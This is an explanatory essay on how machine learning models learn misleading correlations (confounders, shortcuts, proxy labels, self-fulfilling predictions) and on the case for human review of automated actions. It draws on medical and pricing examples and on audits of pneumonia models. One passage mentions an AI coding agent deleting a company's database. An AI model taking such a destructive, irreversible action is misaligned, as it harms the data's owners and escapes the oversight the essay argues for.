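# Bad correlations learned by AI systems in business and medicine, and the case for human review of automated actions

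## What the risk is and what human review is meant to do

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program derives its rules from records of past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such programs to estimate which patients will deteriorate, and companies use them to set prices, screen loan applicants and schedule repairs. AI agents, a newer kind of program, carry out whole tasks by editing files, placing orders or sending commands to machines. All of these systems rely on correlations, or things that tended to occur together in the records, and some correlations that predict well lead to the wrong treatment, price or command. The usual remedy is to have a person check what the system proposes before it takes effect. In medicine, *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European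 Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before they are used.

### How a model learns and how developers test it

Training starts from a table of past cases. Each row holds what staff knew at the time, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and a label for the outcome, such as death or recovery. A computer then adjusts the numbers in a mathematical formula, called the model, until its predictions come close to the labels. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that infinitely many formulas will fit a fixed set of cases perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training finds.

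The label can also be a problem. Often nobody has recorded the thing that matters, so developers use a *proxy label*, a measurable stand-in for it. An insurer that wants to find its sickest members may train a model to predict next year's medical bills, but a sick person who rarely sees a doctor has low bills.

To test the model, developers usually split the records at random before training and keep one part back. A rule that works on the training cases but fails on the held-out cases fits accidents of the training set, a fault known as overfitting. A common test score is the *AUC*, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If a model of hospital deaths has an AUC of 0.8, then given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, it has an 80% chance of assigning the higher risk to the one who died.

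The AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model can put patients in the right order and still estimate every risk at twice its true size. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, consider calibration, the accuracy of the risk estimates themselves, at least as important as ranking. If a model overestimates risk, a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the estimated risk of serious prostate cancer reaches 10 percent will suggest many needless ones.

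Held-out cases come from the same hospital, years and machines as the training cases. *External validation* tests a model on data from a place or period not used in its training, as when a hospital in Leeds tests a model from Boston on its own patients.

An *automated action* is a step that a system carries out itself, as opposed to advice that a person may follow. A screen that shows a nurse a suggested dose gives advice, while a pump that changes the dose on its own takes an automated action. The distinction is less clear in practice. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) argues that when staff accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signs off on it.

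### Chance patterns and real patterns that mislead

Statisticians call a correlation between two things spurious when neither causes the other. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the problem in machine learning, names two sources: coincidence and an outside variable that confounds the relationship. Correlations from these two sources behave very differently when tested.

Suppose that in a set of 200 patient records, the few people who arrived on a Tuesday all happened to recover. A model may learn to associate Tuesday arrivals with recovery. The next 200 patients will probably not show the same pattern, so testing the model on held-out cases exposes the error, and a larger training set makes such coincidences rarer. Ordinary statistical practice handles this nuisance reasonably well.

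The harder problem is a pattern that is real but wrong for the decision at hand. It often comes from a *confounder*, a third factor that influences both the cue and the outcome and so makes them move together. In a factory's maintenance log, for example, the machines serviced most often may also break down most often, because wear leads to both servicing and breakdowns. A model that uses frequent servicing as a warning sign will predict breakdowns correctly, in new records as well as old ones. But a manager who cuts servicing to lower the predicted risk will get more breakdowns. In a well-known medical example, a pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

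Other real patterns fail because the surroundings change. A *shortcut* is an easy cue that a model uses in place of the feature it was meant to learn. For example, if one hospital treats most of the pneumonia and its scanner leaves a mark on its images, a model can use the mark to predict pneumonia. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so a network can tell them apart by position and ignore shape. Held-out pictures can reveal this only if the shapes are in different positions from those in the training pictures.

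For people making decisions, it is useful to define a *spurious correlation* as a pattern that holds in the training data but misleads when the setting changes or when someone acts on it. The link between servicing and breakdowns is one example. This definition deliberately differs from the statistical one. Bell and Wang give the example of the moon, whose phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night. Brightness does not cause the tide, but a model could forecast tides from it fairly well, and this would do no harm unless someone tried to change the tide by changing the brightness. Whether a correlation is safe to use therefore depends on the purpose. A count of past services can help a company decide how many spare parts to order, but it is a terrible guide to which services to cancel.

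### The argument for checking first

The case for human review has four premises:

1. Models learn patterns that mislead when someone acts on them.
2. Ordinary testing often misses these patterns.
3. Some actions on stored data, patients or equipment are irreversible.
4. A competent person would catch enough of the resulting errors.

The conclusion is that a person should check such actions before they take effect.

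Testing often misses bad correlations because of how developers draw their test cases. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026), in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, note that a random split leaves the same biases in the training and test data, which hides a model's reliance on them. External validation can expose reliance on a scanner mark, but Van Calster and colleagues warn that a single such test covers only one place at one time, while patients, measuring methods and standards of care vary between places and change over time. They add that when staff treat the patients whom a model flags, they change the outcomes that the model was predicting, and nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Testing on old records cannot remove this difficulty. However, according to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a model with a large, representative training set and sound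 internal testing may not need immediate external validation.

The case for human review also depends on some mistakes being irreversible. If every mistake were easy to repair, an organisation could let the system act and correct its mistakes afterwards. An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo at acceptable cost, such as deleting a customer database that has no backup. An AI coding agent has already deleted the database of the software company PocketOS. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly treats a software agent's action as irreversible if no compensating step exists or the cost of that step is prohibitive.

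Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure how much it costs to undo an action. Their shopping agent can always undo "add to cart" for one unit of cost. Undoing an order means getting back to a cart with the item in it. If the item has shipped, this costs at least twelve units: ten to return it, one to search for it again and one to put it back in the cart. The cost has no upper limit, because the item may become unavailable on each new attempt. Knowing that a low-cost recovery is possible is therefore much less useful to a manager than knowing a guaranteed maximum cost. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that actions without an acceptable maximum may warrant human approval.

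A backup alone is not always enough to undo a change to a file or database. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for exact restoration in *Can You Undo It?*. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the party responsible must already be able to restore it without another person's help, and outsiders must not have seen the change or acted on it. A public message fails the last condition even if its sender deletes it within a minute. Restoring a file may also erase work that a colleague has since added.

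Much also depends on what "competent" and "enough" mean when applied to the reviewer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI systems that write and defend software, defines competence through conditions that an organisation can measure. Reviewers must be able to do the task unaided and must keep in practice. They need more time than a competent person takes to decide, and they need to see the evidence and the machine's own uncertainty when they decide. A manager can test all this by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. "Enough" is harder to define, because the errors that reviewers catch have to outweigh the delay, the wages and any new errors that the reviewers introduce.

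### Reviewing a model and reviewing an action

People can intervene at two points. One is *model review*, in which they examine what a model has learned, before or during its use. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) describes a form of this in which clinicians flag variables that could not plausibly cause the outcome but may accompany it because of hospital routine, such as an instrument that surgeons use only at one stage of a disease. Developers then alter the flagged variable and check whether the prediction changes.

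*Action review* means that a person approves, changes or stops a single proposed action before it takes effect. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a working example for AI agents. Its developers mark each type of action as always irreversible (uploading a file), never irreversible (scrolling a page) or possibly irreversible (clicking a button). The system asks the user before every always-irreversible action and runs never-irreversible actions without asking. A language model decides whether to ask about possibly irreversible actions, so the choice of what a person reviews is partly automated.

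Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, draw a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, and systemic oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and retrain or redesign the system. Within action review, Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approval requirements, under which nothing happens until a person says yes, from vetoes, under which the system proceeds unless a person intervenes. The difference is considerable for irreversible actions, because a veto gives no protection while the reviewer is away.

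Success at inspecting a model does not show that a supervisor would catch the bad commands it produces, or the reverse, because the two kinds of reviewers have different information. An engineer who inspects the maintenance model can notice that frequent servicing raises the predicted risk, and can ask why. A shift supervisor told to skip Thursday's service on one pump sees only a plausible instruction, which does not reveal that pattern, and may have half a minute to review it where the engineer may have weeks. But the supervisor may know that the pump began to leak this morning, which no table of past cases contains. Even if the supervisor stops the command for that reason, it does not follow that anyone could have found its cause in the model beforehand.

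The premises call for different kinds of evidence. Theory can explain how an accurate prediction leads to a harmful action, while audits of trained models show whether real models have learned such patterns. Audits and results from systems in daily use also provide evidence about the weakness of ordinary testing, and audits are especially useful when a flawed model had already scored well on held-out cases. Incident reports can establish that a particular action was irreversible, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens because people don't report actions that went well. Direct evidence about reviewers' ability comes from experiments in which people are shown AI output and from records of legally required reviews. Decision analysis compares the burden of checking with the harm from errors, which helps determine whether the premises support the conclusion.

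### Two doubts about the reviewer

Many critics doubt that reviewers will notice the errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) objects that such policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) raise a similar objection about medicine in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*. The psychology behind this concern predates current AI. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, describes how people monitor a machine less closely the more reliable it is, so they may not be looking for an error when a rare one occurs. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, as when a pharmacist who would have questioned a dose approves it because the screen shows it as correct.

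Reviewers who notice an error may still not correct it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues imagine a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Agreeing with the tool may put the patient through a needless and possibly harmful procedure, but disagreeing means extra paperwork for the specialist and, if the tool is right, legal liability for the delay.

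Defenders of review answer that organisations can design it better. One proposal is *cognitive forcing*, which makes reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's. For example, a radiologist would write down a reading of the scan before opening the AI's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several measures, including this one, asking reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

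The other doubt is that a person who checks an accurate AI system may make its results worse, a concern that grows as AI improves. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared statistical prediction with expert judgment and sided with the statistics, which met with hostility from many clinicians, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla renewed the argument in an August 2026 medical journal essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians at a task, physicians who step in to correct it will probably lower its performance, partly because experts distrust algorithms even when told that they are more accurate. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics,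 2026) notes the essay's caveat that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. It also notes that Neal Khosla runs an AI health company in which Vinod Khosla has invested. The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay's view and insists that doctors must stay in the loop, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

Some invented figures illustrate both doubts. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions and gets 100 wrong, and a reviewer catches 60 of those errors but also spoils 2 percent of the 900 correct actions. Review then cuts the errors from 100 to 58. If the system improves until it gets only 10 wrong and the reviewer's rates stay the same, the reviewer catches 6 errors and spoils about 20 correct actions, so the total rises from 10 to about 24. Both results would be worse if the reviewer caught fewer errors. But these totals count every error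 equally. If the 6 errors caught were deletions of live databases, and the 20 spoiled actions were needless refusals that each delayed somebody by an afternoon, the company would still want the reviewer.

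## Theory: why an accurate prediction can recommend the wrong action

A manager who consults a model before acting usually wants to know what would happen if the company did something different, but a model built from past records estimates what tended to happen in similar cases. Statisticians write the model's estimate as P(outcome | feature), the probability of the outcome among cases that have the feature. The manager needs P(outcome | do(action)), the probability of the outcome if someone carries out the action regardless of the circumstances. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the "do" notation to distinguish the two. For example, P(storm | low reading) is high because a low barometer reading often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so P(storm | do(low reading)) is no higher than usual.

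### A worked example: hotel prices

The economist Susan Athey illustrates the difference with hotels in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019). Hotels raise their prices as they fill up, so their records show high prices when rooms are full. Competitors publish their prices but not their occupancy, so a hotel chain can use this pattern to estimate how full they are. But it can't use the pattern to predict what would happen if it raised its own prices. *Demand Estimation Using Managerial Responses to Automated Price Recommendations* cites a 2017 article by Athey on the same point and adds that researchers have widely documented the correlation in real hotel data.

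Some invented figures show how large the error can be. A hotel with 100 rooms charges 200 a night in high season, when it is 90 percent full, and 100 in low season, when it is 50 percent full. The seasons are equally long. Within either season, every extra 10 on the price lowers occupancy by 2 percentage points. A model fitted to price but not season predicts 4 points more occupancy for every extra 10, because occupancy is 40 points higher when the price is 100 higher.

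On that estimate, a price of 225 would fill the hotel. If the manager charged 225 in low season, occupancy would actually fall to 25 percent. Revenue from rooms would still edge up, from 5,000 a night to 5,625, but a manager who expected 22,500 and hired staff for a full hotel would lose money. The same thing happens if the hotel charges one price all year:

| Price all year | High season | Low season | True average | Model's estimate |
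|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| 200 | 90% | 30% | 60% | 90% |

The model expects a rise from 150 to 200 to add 20 points, and it takes away 10. The mistake lies in how the model weights the seasons:

- P(full | price) = sum over seasons of P(full | price, season) × P(season | price)
- P(full | do(price)) = sum over seasons of P(full | price, season) × P(season)

In the records, every night priced at 200 is in high season, so the first formula gives high season all the weight. If the manager charges 200 all year, half the nights at that price are in low season.

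If the records include the season, prices vary somewhat within each season, and season is the only confounder, an analyst can use the second formula and get the right answer. But a trade fair or a rival's closure could also push up both prices and bookings, and perhaps nobody recorded those. Athey points out that even unlimited data of the same kind cannot show whether a confounder is missing, because the bias is the same in the training cases and the test cases. Held-out testing even favours the wrong model here, because the held-out nights come from the same pricing habits, and a model that exploits the misleading pattern will fit them better than one with the true effect of price. To learn the true effect, the hotel could vary its prices at random for a while, or study price changes unrelated to demand, such as those that followed a rise in its costs.

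Businesses make similar mistakes about customers. In *The Perils of Applying AI Prediction to Complex Decisions*, an interview by Klotz, Athey describes services that predict which customers will buy if a call centre rings them. Many would have bought anyway, and the people a call would persuade may be less likely to buy overall. In 2012, eBay found that some advertisements that had looked very effective brought in no new customers, because the people who saw them were already on their way to the site.

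### How bad correlations get into the data

Anyone in the hotel trade would think of the season. Other sources of misleading patterns are harder to notice.

Past treatment can hide a risk. Suppose that 20 percent of pneumonia patients with a certain lung condition would die under ordinary care, but only 5 percent die in intensive care. Among other pneumonia patients, 8 percent die. If doctors have always sent patients with the condition to intensive care, their recorded death rate is 5 percent, and a model trained on those records will rate them as safer than the rest. The prediction is correct as long as doctors keep sending them to intensive care. A hospital that uses it to decide who can go home exposes these patients to the 20 percent risk. The pneumonia model mentioned earlier rated patients with asthma as lower risk for this reason.

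Past decisions also determine whose outcomes are recorded. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, examines judges' decisions about whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. According to the abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, crime outcomes exist only for the defendants whom judges released. Lending has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 people with irregular incomes apply to a bank, and loan officers approve the 100 who impress them most, of whom 95 repay. If 70 percent of the other 900 would have repaid, the true repayment rate for the whole group is 72.5 percent, but the bank's records show 95 percent. A model trained on those records will predict that applicants with irregular incomes nearly always repay, and an automated lender that relies on it will approve hundreds of people whom the officers had good reason to refuse.

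When a model is trained on a proxy label, the fault is in the target. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list the difficulty of measuring what people care about as a recurring flaw of systems that base decisions on predictions about individuals. The insurer's medical bills were one example. Similarly, a factory that wants to find failing machines might train a model on repair requests. But one operator might report every rattle, while the night shift reports nothing until a machine stops. The model could predict the requests perfectly and still send mechanics to the wrong machines. A better test score would not help, because the test uses the same label.

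Models can also rely on traces left by the equipment and procedures that produced their data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes networks that predicted cancer from the staining practices of particular laboratories, and an image classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Pathak and colleagues list speech models that rely on a microphone's frequency signature and hospital models that rely on timestamps or the brand of a monitor.

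Finally, the input may already reflect an expert's suspicion. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks are very informative, since the surgeon may have known things that no photograph shows, and a model trained to get the best possible test score should use them. But the model is meant to help decide which spots are suspicious, before anyone has marked them. A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would have the same flaw if it relied on doctors' orders for antibiotics, because it would raise the alarm mainly for patients whose doctors were already worried.

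### Why training favours shortcuts

When a shortcut and a true sign are both available, a model often learns to rely on the shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) states the condition: in the training data, the shortcut adds information about the label beyond what the true sign provides, but once the model is in use, the shortcut adds none.

Suppose half the X-rays in a training set from one hospital show a disease. A mark on the film matches the diagnosis in 95 percent of cases, and a shadow on the lung, the true sign, matches it in 85 percent. A model that follows the mark will be right 95 percent of the time in training and on held-out films from the same hospital, so it will look ten points better than a model that follows the shadow. At a second hospital, where the mark has nothing to do with the disease, its accuracy drops to 50 percent. At a third,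 where the mark points to the wrong diagnosis in 95 percent of cases, its accuracy drops to 5 percent. The model that follows the shadow would be right 85 percent of the time at all three hospitals.

Giving the model access to both the mark and the shadow would not help in this example. If their errors are independent, then whenever they disagree, the odds are more than three to one that the mark is right. The most accurate yes-or-no rule for the training data therefore follows the mark every time, and the shadow affects only how confident the model is. The training has worked correctly and found the best answer to the problem that the developers set.

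Neural networks add to the problem because they tend to learn features that are easy to fit, such as a background colour, before more complex ones that matter. Delzer and Bender describe this tendency as a "simplicity bias". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that a network initially learns a common and strong shortcut faster than the real feature.

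LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed the process through training in a small network. Each input is a string of plus and minus ones. The true label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither is useful alone. The third entry is a shortcut that agrees with the label most of the time. After each batch of examples, training makes small corrections based on the network's errors. The response to the shortcut grows exponentially, and the network soon classifies most examples correctly. With fewer errors to correct, learning slows, and the network hardly learns the true rule. Its accuracy eventually approaches 100 percent where the shortcut agrees with the label and zero where it disagrees. This happens even with about as many examples as the network would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut.

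The proof covers only extreme cases, in which the share of examples that contradict the shortcut shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer. For a shortcut of fixed strength, like the 95 percent mark, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule too, though it does not forget the shortcut. Networks also do not always learn the shortcut first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut is easier to learn the more closely it matches the true label, but in a set of bird photographs a network learned one shortcut before the true label and another after it. Longer training and more counterexamples may therefore help in some cases, but they would not help with the film mark if the developers judged the model only by its score on held-out films.

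### Equal test scores, different behaviour

In the X-ray example, choosing by test score selects the wrong model. Often the test score doesn't favor any one model, because the training procedure can return many that do equally well on held-out cases. D'Amour and colleagues call such a procedure *underspecified*. Which model the developers get then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers from which training starts.

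One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease each day and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only this difference can be estimated from the data. The growth rate is 0.2 a day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, but also if β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs fit the first weeks equally well. Yet the model predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5 percent with the second. A health ministry would prepare very different numbers of hospital beds depending on which pair it used.

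The same thing happens with real medical data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in their random starting values at the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical check suggested that the smaller number of photographs from the new camera type did not explain the difference. Two of the networks had similar calibration on every familiar camera type but markedly different calibration on the new one. The team also built 1,000 models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes, each using a different selection of genetic variants that are nearly interchangeable in the data. The models did about equally well on British test subjects, but their scores varied far more on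 people from other backgrounds. A model's score on British subjects was only weakly correlated with its score on the others (the rank correlation was 0.135).

Engineers who have reviewed one trained model therefore cannot assume that the next version will behave the same way, even if the data and code have not changed. In the hotel price and ink mark examples, a model that avoids the bad pattern loses some accuracy on the test. But when a procedure is underspecified, a sound model may score as well as an unsound one, and developers can look for the sound one by testing the behaviour they need, for example on photographs from an unfamiliar camera.

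### Predictions that make themselves come true

Once a model is in use, its predictions change what people do, and this can make a harmful model look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that offers radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But these were the patients whom radiotherapy helped, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it.

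To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to the first group, 70 of whom survive six months either way. In the second group, 50 survive with it and 30 without. When the centre treated everyone, 120 patients survived, compared with 100 under the new rule.

The model's AUC meanwhile improves. The AUC compares each survivor with each patient who died. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had the slow tumour and the other patient the fast one, and a pair with the same kind of tumour counts as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 under the old policy to 0.70 under the new one, because withdrawing treatment has widened the survival gap between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved, while 20 more patients in every 200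 died.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this must happen. They consider a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The hospital then uses the model's predictions to treat one group and not the other, while the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never hurts anyone's chances and the hospital gives it to those with the better predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall. The change is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the group that loses the treatment was benefiting from it. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past data, so even successful external validation doesn't rule out harm. In their simulations, harmful models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

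A model can also help patients while its AUC falls. Suppose that without treatment, 10 of 100 patients the model labels low-risk and 40 of 100 it labels high-risk would have heart attacks. The hospital then treats the high-risk group, and only 15 of them have heart attacks. This prevents 25 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar outcomes. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might switch it off even though it was helping to prevent heart attacks.

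Checking calibration does not solve the problem either. In the radiotherapy example, the model's estimate of 50 percent survival for fast-growing tumours would turn out too high, which could alert the hospital. But the estimate of 40 percent for high-risk heart patients would also turn out wrong, because the model prompted treatment that helped them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model can be well calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changed no treatment that affected outcomes. They recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

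Action review would probably not catch the radiotherapy error. A doctor who approves each decision sees a patient with an aggressive tumour and a poor forecast, and afterwards usually sees the patient die, as predicted. The doctor could see the harm only by comparing these patients with similar ones who received radiotherapy, and under the new rule there are none. A doctor who knew that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiation might object, but that knowledge would be more useful to whoever reviews the rule before the centre adopts it.

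The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not cover cases in which a model uses many features or in which doctors had already been choosing whom to treat, and it leaves these for later work. Both are common in hospitals. The worry is still realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid treating patients whose expected outcome is poor.

### When correlation is enough

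Many useful decisions, like the order for spare parts mentioned earlier, don't require any knowledge of cause and effect. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) contrast two people. One faces a drought and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain before paying for one. The other sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. A forecast is enough for the second person, because carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather.

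They express this in a formula. Let π be the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome. Then a small change in the action changes the payoff by

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on Y, so calculating it requires a prediction of Y. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the effect of the action on the outcome. It is zero for umbrellas, because carrying one does not change the weather, so that decision requires only a prediction.

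Their real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who will die of something else within the year. They trained a model on 65,395 past operations, using 3,305 facts from insurance claims, to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, and tested it on another 32,695 operations. About 4 percent of all patients died in that period. Among the 1 percent whom the model rated riskiest, 56 percent died according to the paper's text and 43.5 percent according to its table. They estimate that operating on other eligible patients instead of the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year.

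Even here some causal assumptions remain. Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month because the surgery itself might have caused them. They also used signs such as visits for joint pain and physical therapy to check whether the riskiest patients had more to gain from a new joint, and found no significant difference. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports Athey's reply that such a model can identify patients who should not have the operation, but not which of the others would benefit most. That seems right, but prediction still has many uses. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found in each case that the benefits came at no net cost to the public. They think this justifies more development and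 careful evaluation, but not necessarily immediate expansion.

So when reviewing a model, it is useful to ask whether the action can change the outcome that the model predicts. If it can't, a confounder does no harm as long as the correlation holds, but the correlation may break when circumstances change. Athey imagines a model that has learned to recognise cats in videos partly by the presence of a piano. If filming dogs at pianos then became popular, the model might mistake the dogs for cats. A company that retrains its model every day would soon correct the error, but lenders and hospitals may keep the same scoring model for years.

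The hotel and cancer centre examples show that an accurate model can give harmful advice, and the proofs show that it will under certain conditions, but only measurement can show how often those conditions hold among the models in use. Chipman mentions one such measurement, from a company that wanted to stop customers from leaving. The customers most likely to leave and those whom an intervention would do most to keep overlapped by only 50 percent. The figure may be quite different at other companies.

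## Audits of trained medical models

People audit a trained model to find out which features its predictions depend on. Medicine is a good field for such audits because several hospitals have published large collections of labelled scans that outsiders can use to train and test models.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to predict each patient's chance of dying, admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. A program that learns readable if-then rules was less accurate than the networks,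 but it produced a surprising rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

The rule fit the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. An insurer could safely use the rule to estimate next year's costs, but the project's aim was to decide who should receive hospital care.

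Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but as a single negative weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive. The researchers were certain that the neural networks had learned it too, and they knew of ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the networks anyway, because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression and never used the neural networks to guide patient care.

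Model review succeeded in the best-known example of a dangerous medical correlation. Reviewers found the problem before anyone used the model, by reading a different, rule-based model trained on the same kind of data. They were also lucky, since the rule learner might not have produced a rule about asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 14,199 of these patients with a model that people can read and edit. It has one graph for each feature, such as age or temperature, showing how much each value raises or lowers the risk, and a few charts for pairs of features. The prediction is the sum of these effects. On these records, the model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method whose results are hard to read.

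The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, and an expert could delete it or redraw it. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as safer, two patterns nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, early and aggressive care, and would remove or edit those graphs too if further investigation confirmed it. Other graphs reflected how staff had kept the records. For example, patients with no result for a common kidney test appeared to be at low risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

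Reading a model this way has limits. The graphs still show only correlations, and Caruana and colleagues warn that a graph can change when developers add or remove other features. This may be why Caruana later advised against simply deleting the asthma column. Other columns, such as wheezing, could carry part of the same pattern, and nobody would then see it labeled as asthma. The pneumonia model had 56 graphs and charts, but the team's model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, too many for an expert to examine carefully. The method also relies on what the reader already knows. The asthma rule looked wrong to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a false rule about an unfamiliar blood test might look reasonable.

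### X-rays that reveal their hospital

Auditors of image models change the data and watch how the predictions respond, because these models have no column labelled "asthma" to inspect. The network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had almost seven million adjustable numbers, and nobody could read a medical rule from them.

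Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2 percent of the images showed pneumonia, and Mount Sinai in New York, where 34.2 percent did. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from the third, in Indiana. When the researchers ranked the NIH and Mount Sinai images by hospital alone, the AUC was 0.861.

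The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training images, since the network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined score is higher because many of the pairs used to calculate it compare a sick patient at Mount Sinai with a healthy one at the NIH, and a network that recognises the hospital ranks most of those pairs correctly. Doctors never have to make that comparison. The network did not get worse in Indiana, because it had never scored 0.931 at any single hospital.

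A second network, trained only to recognise where an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9 percent of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right. But most parts of an image were enough on their own to show that it came from the NIH, so cropping out the tokens would not have solved the problem.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so a lower score at a new one does not prove that the model used a shortcut. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Every set had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5 percent.

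| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

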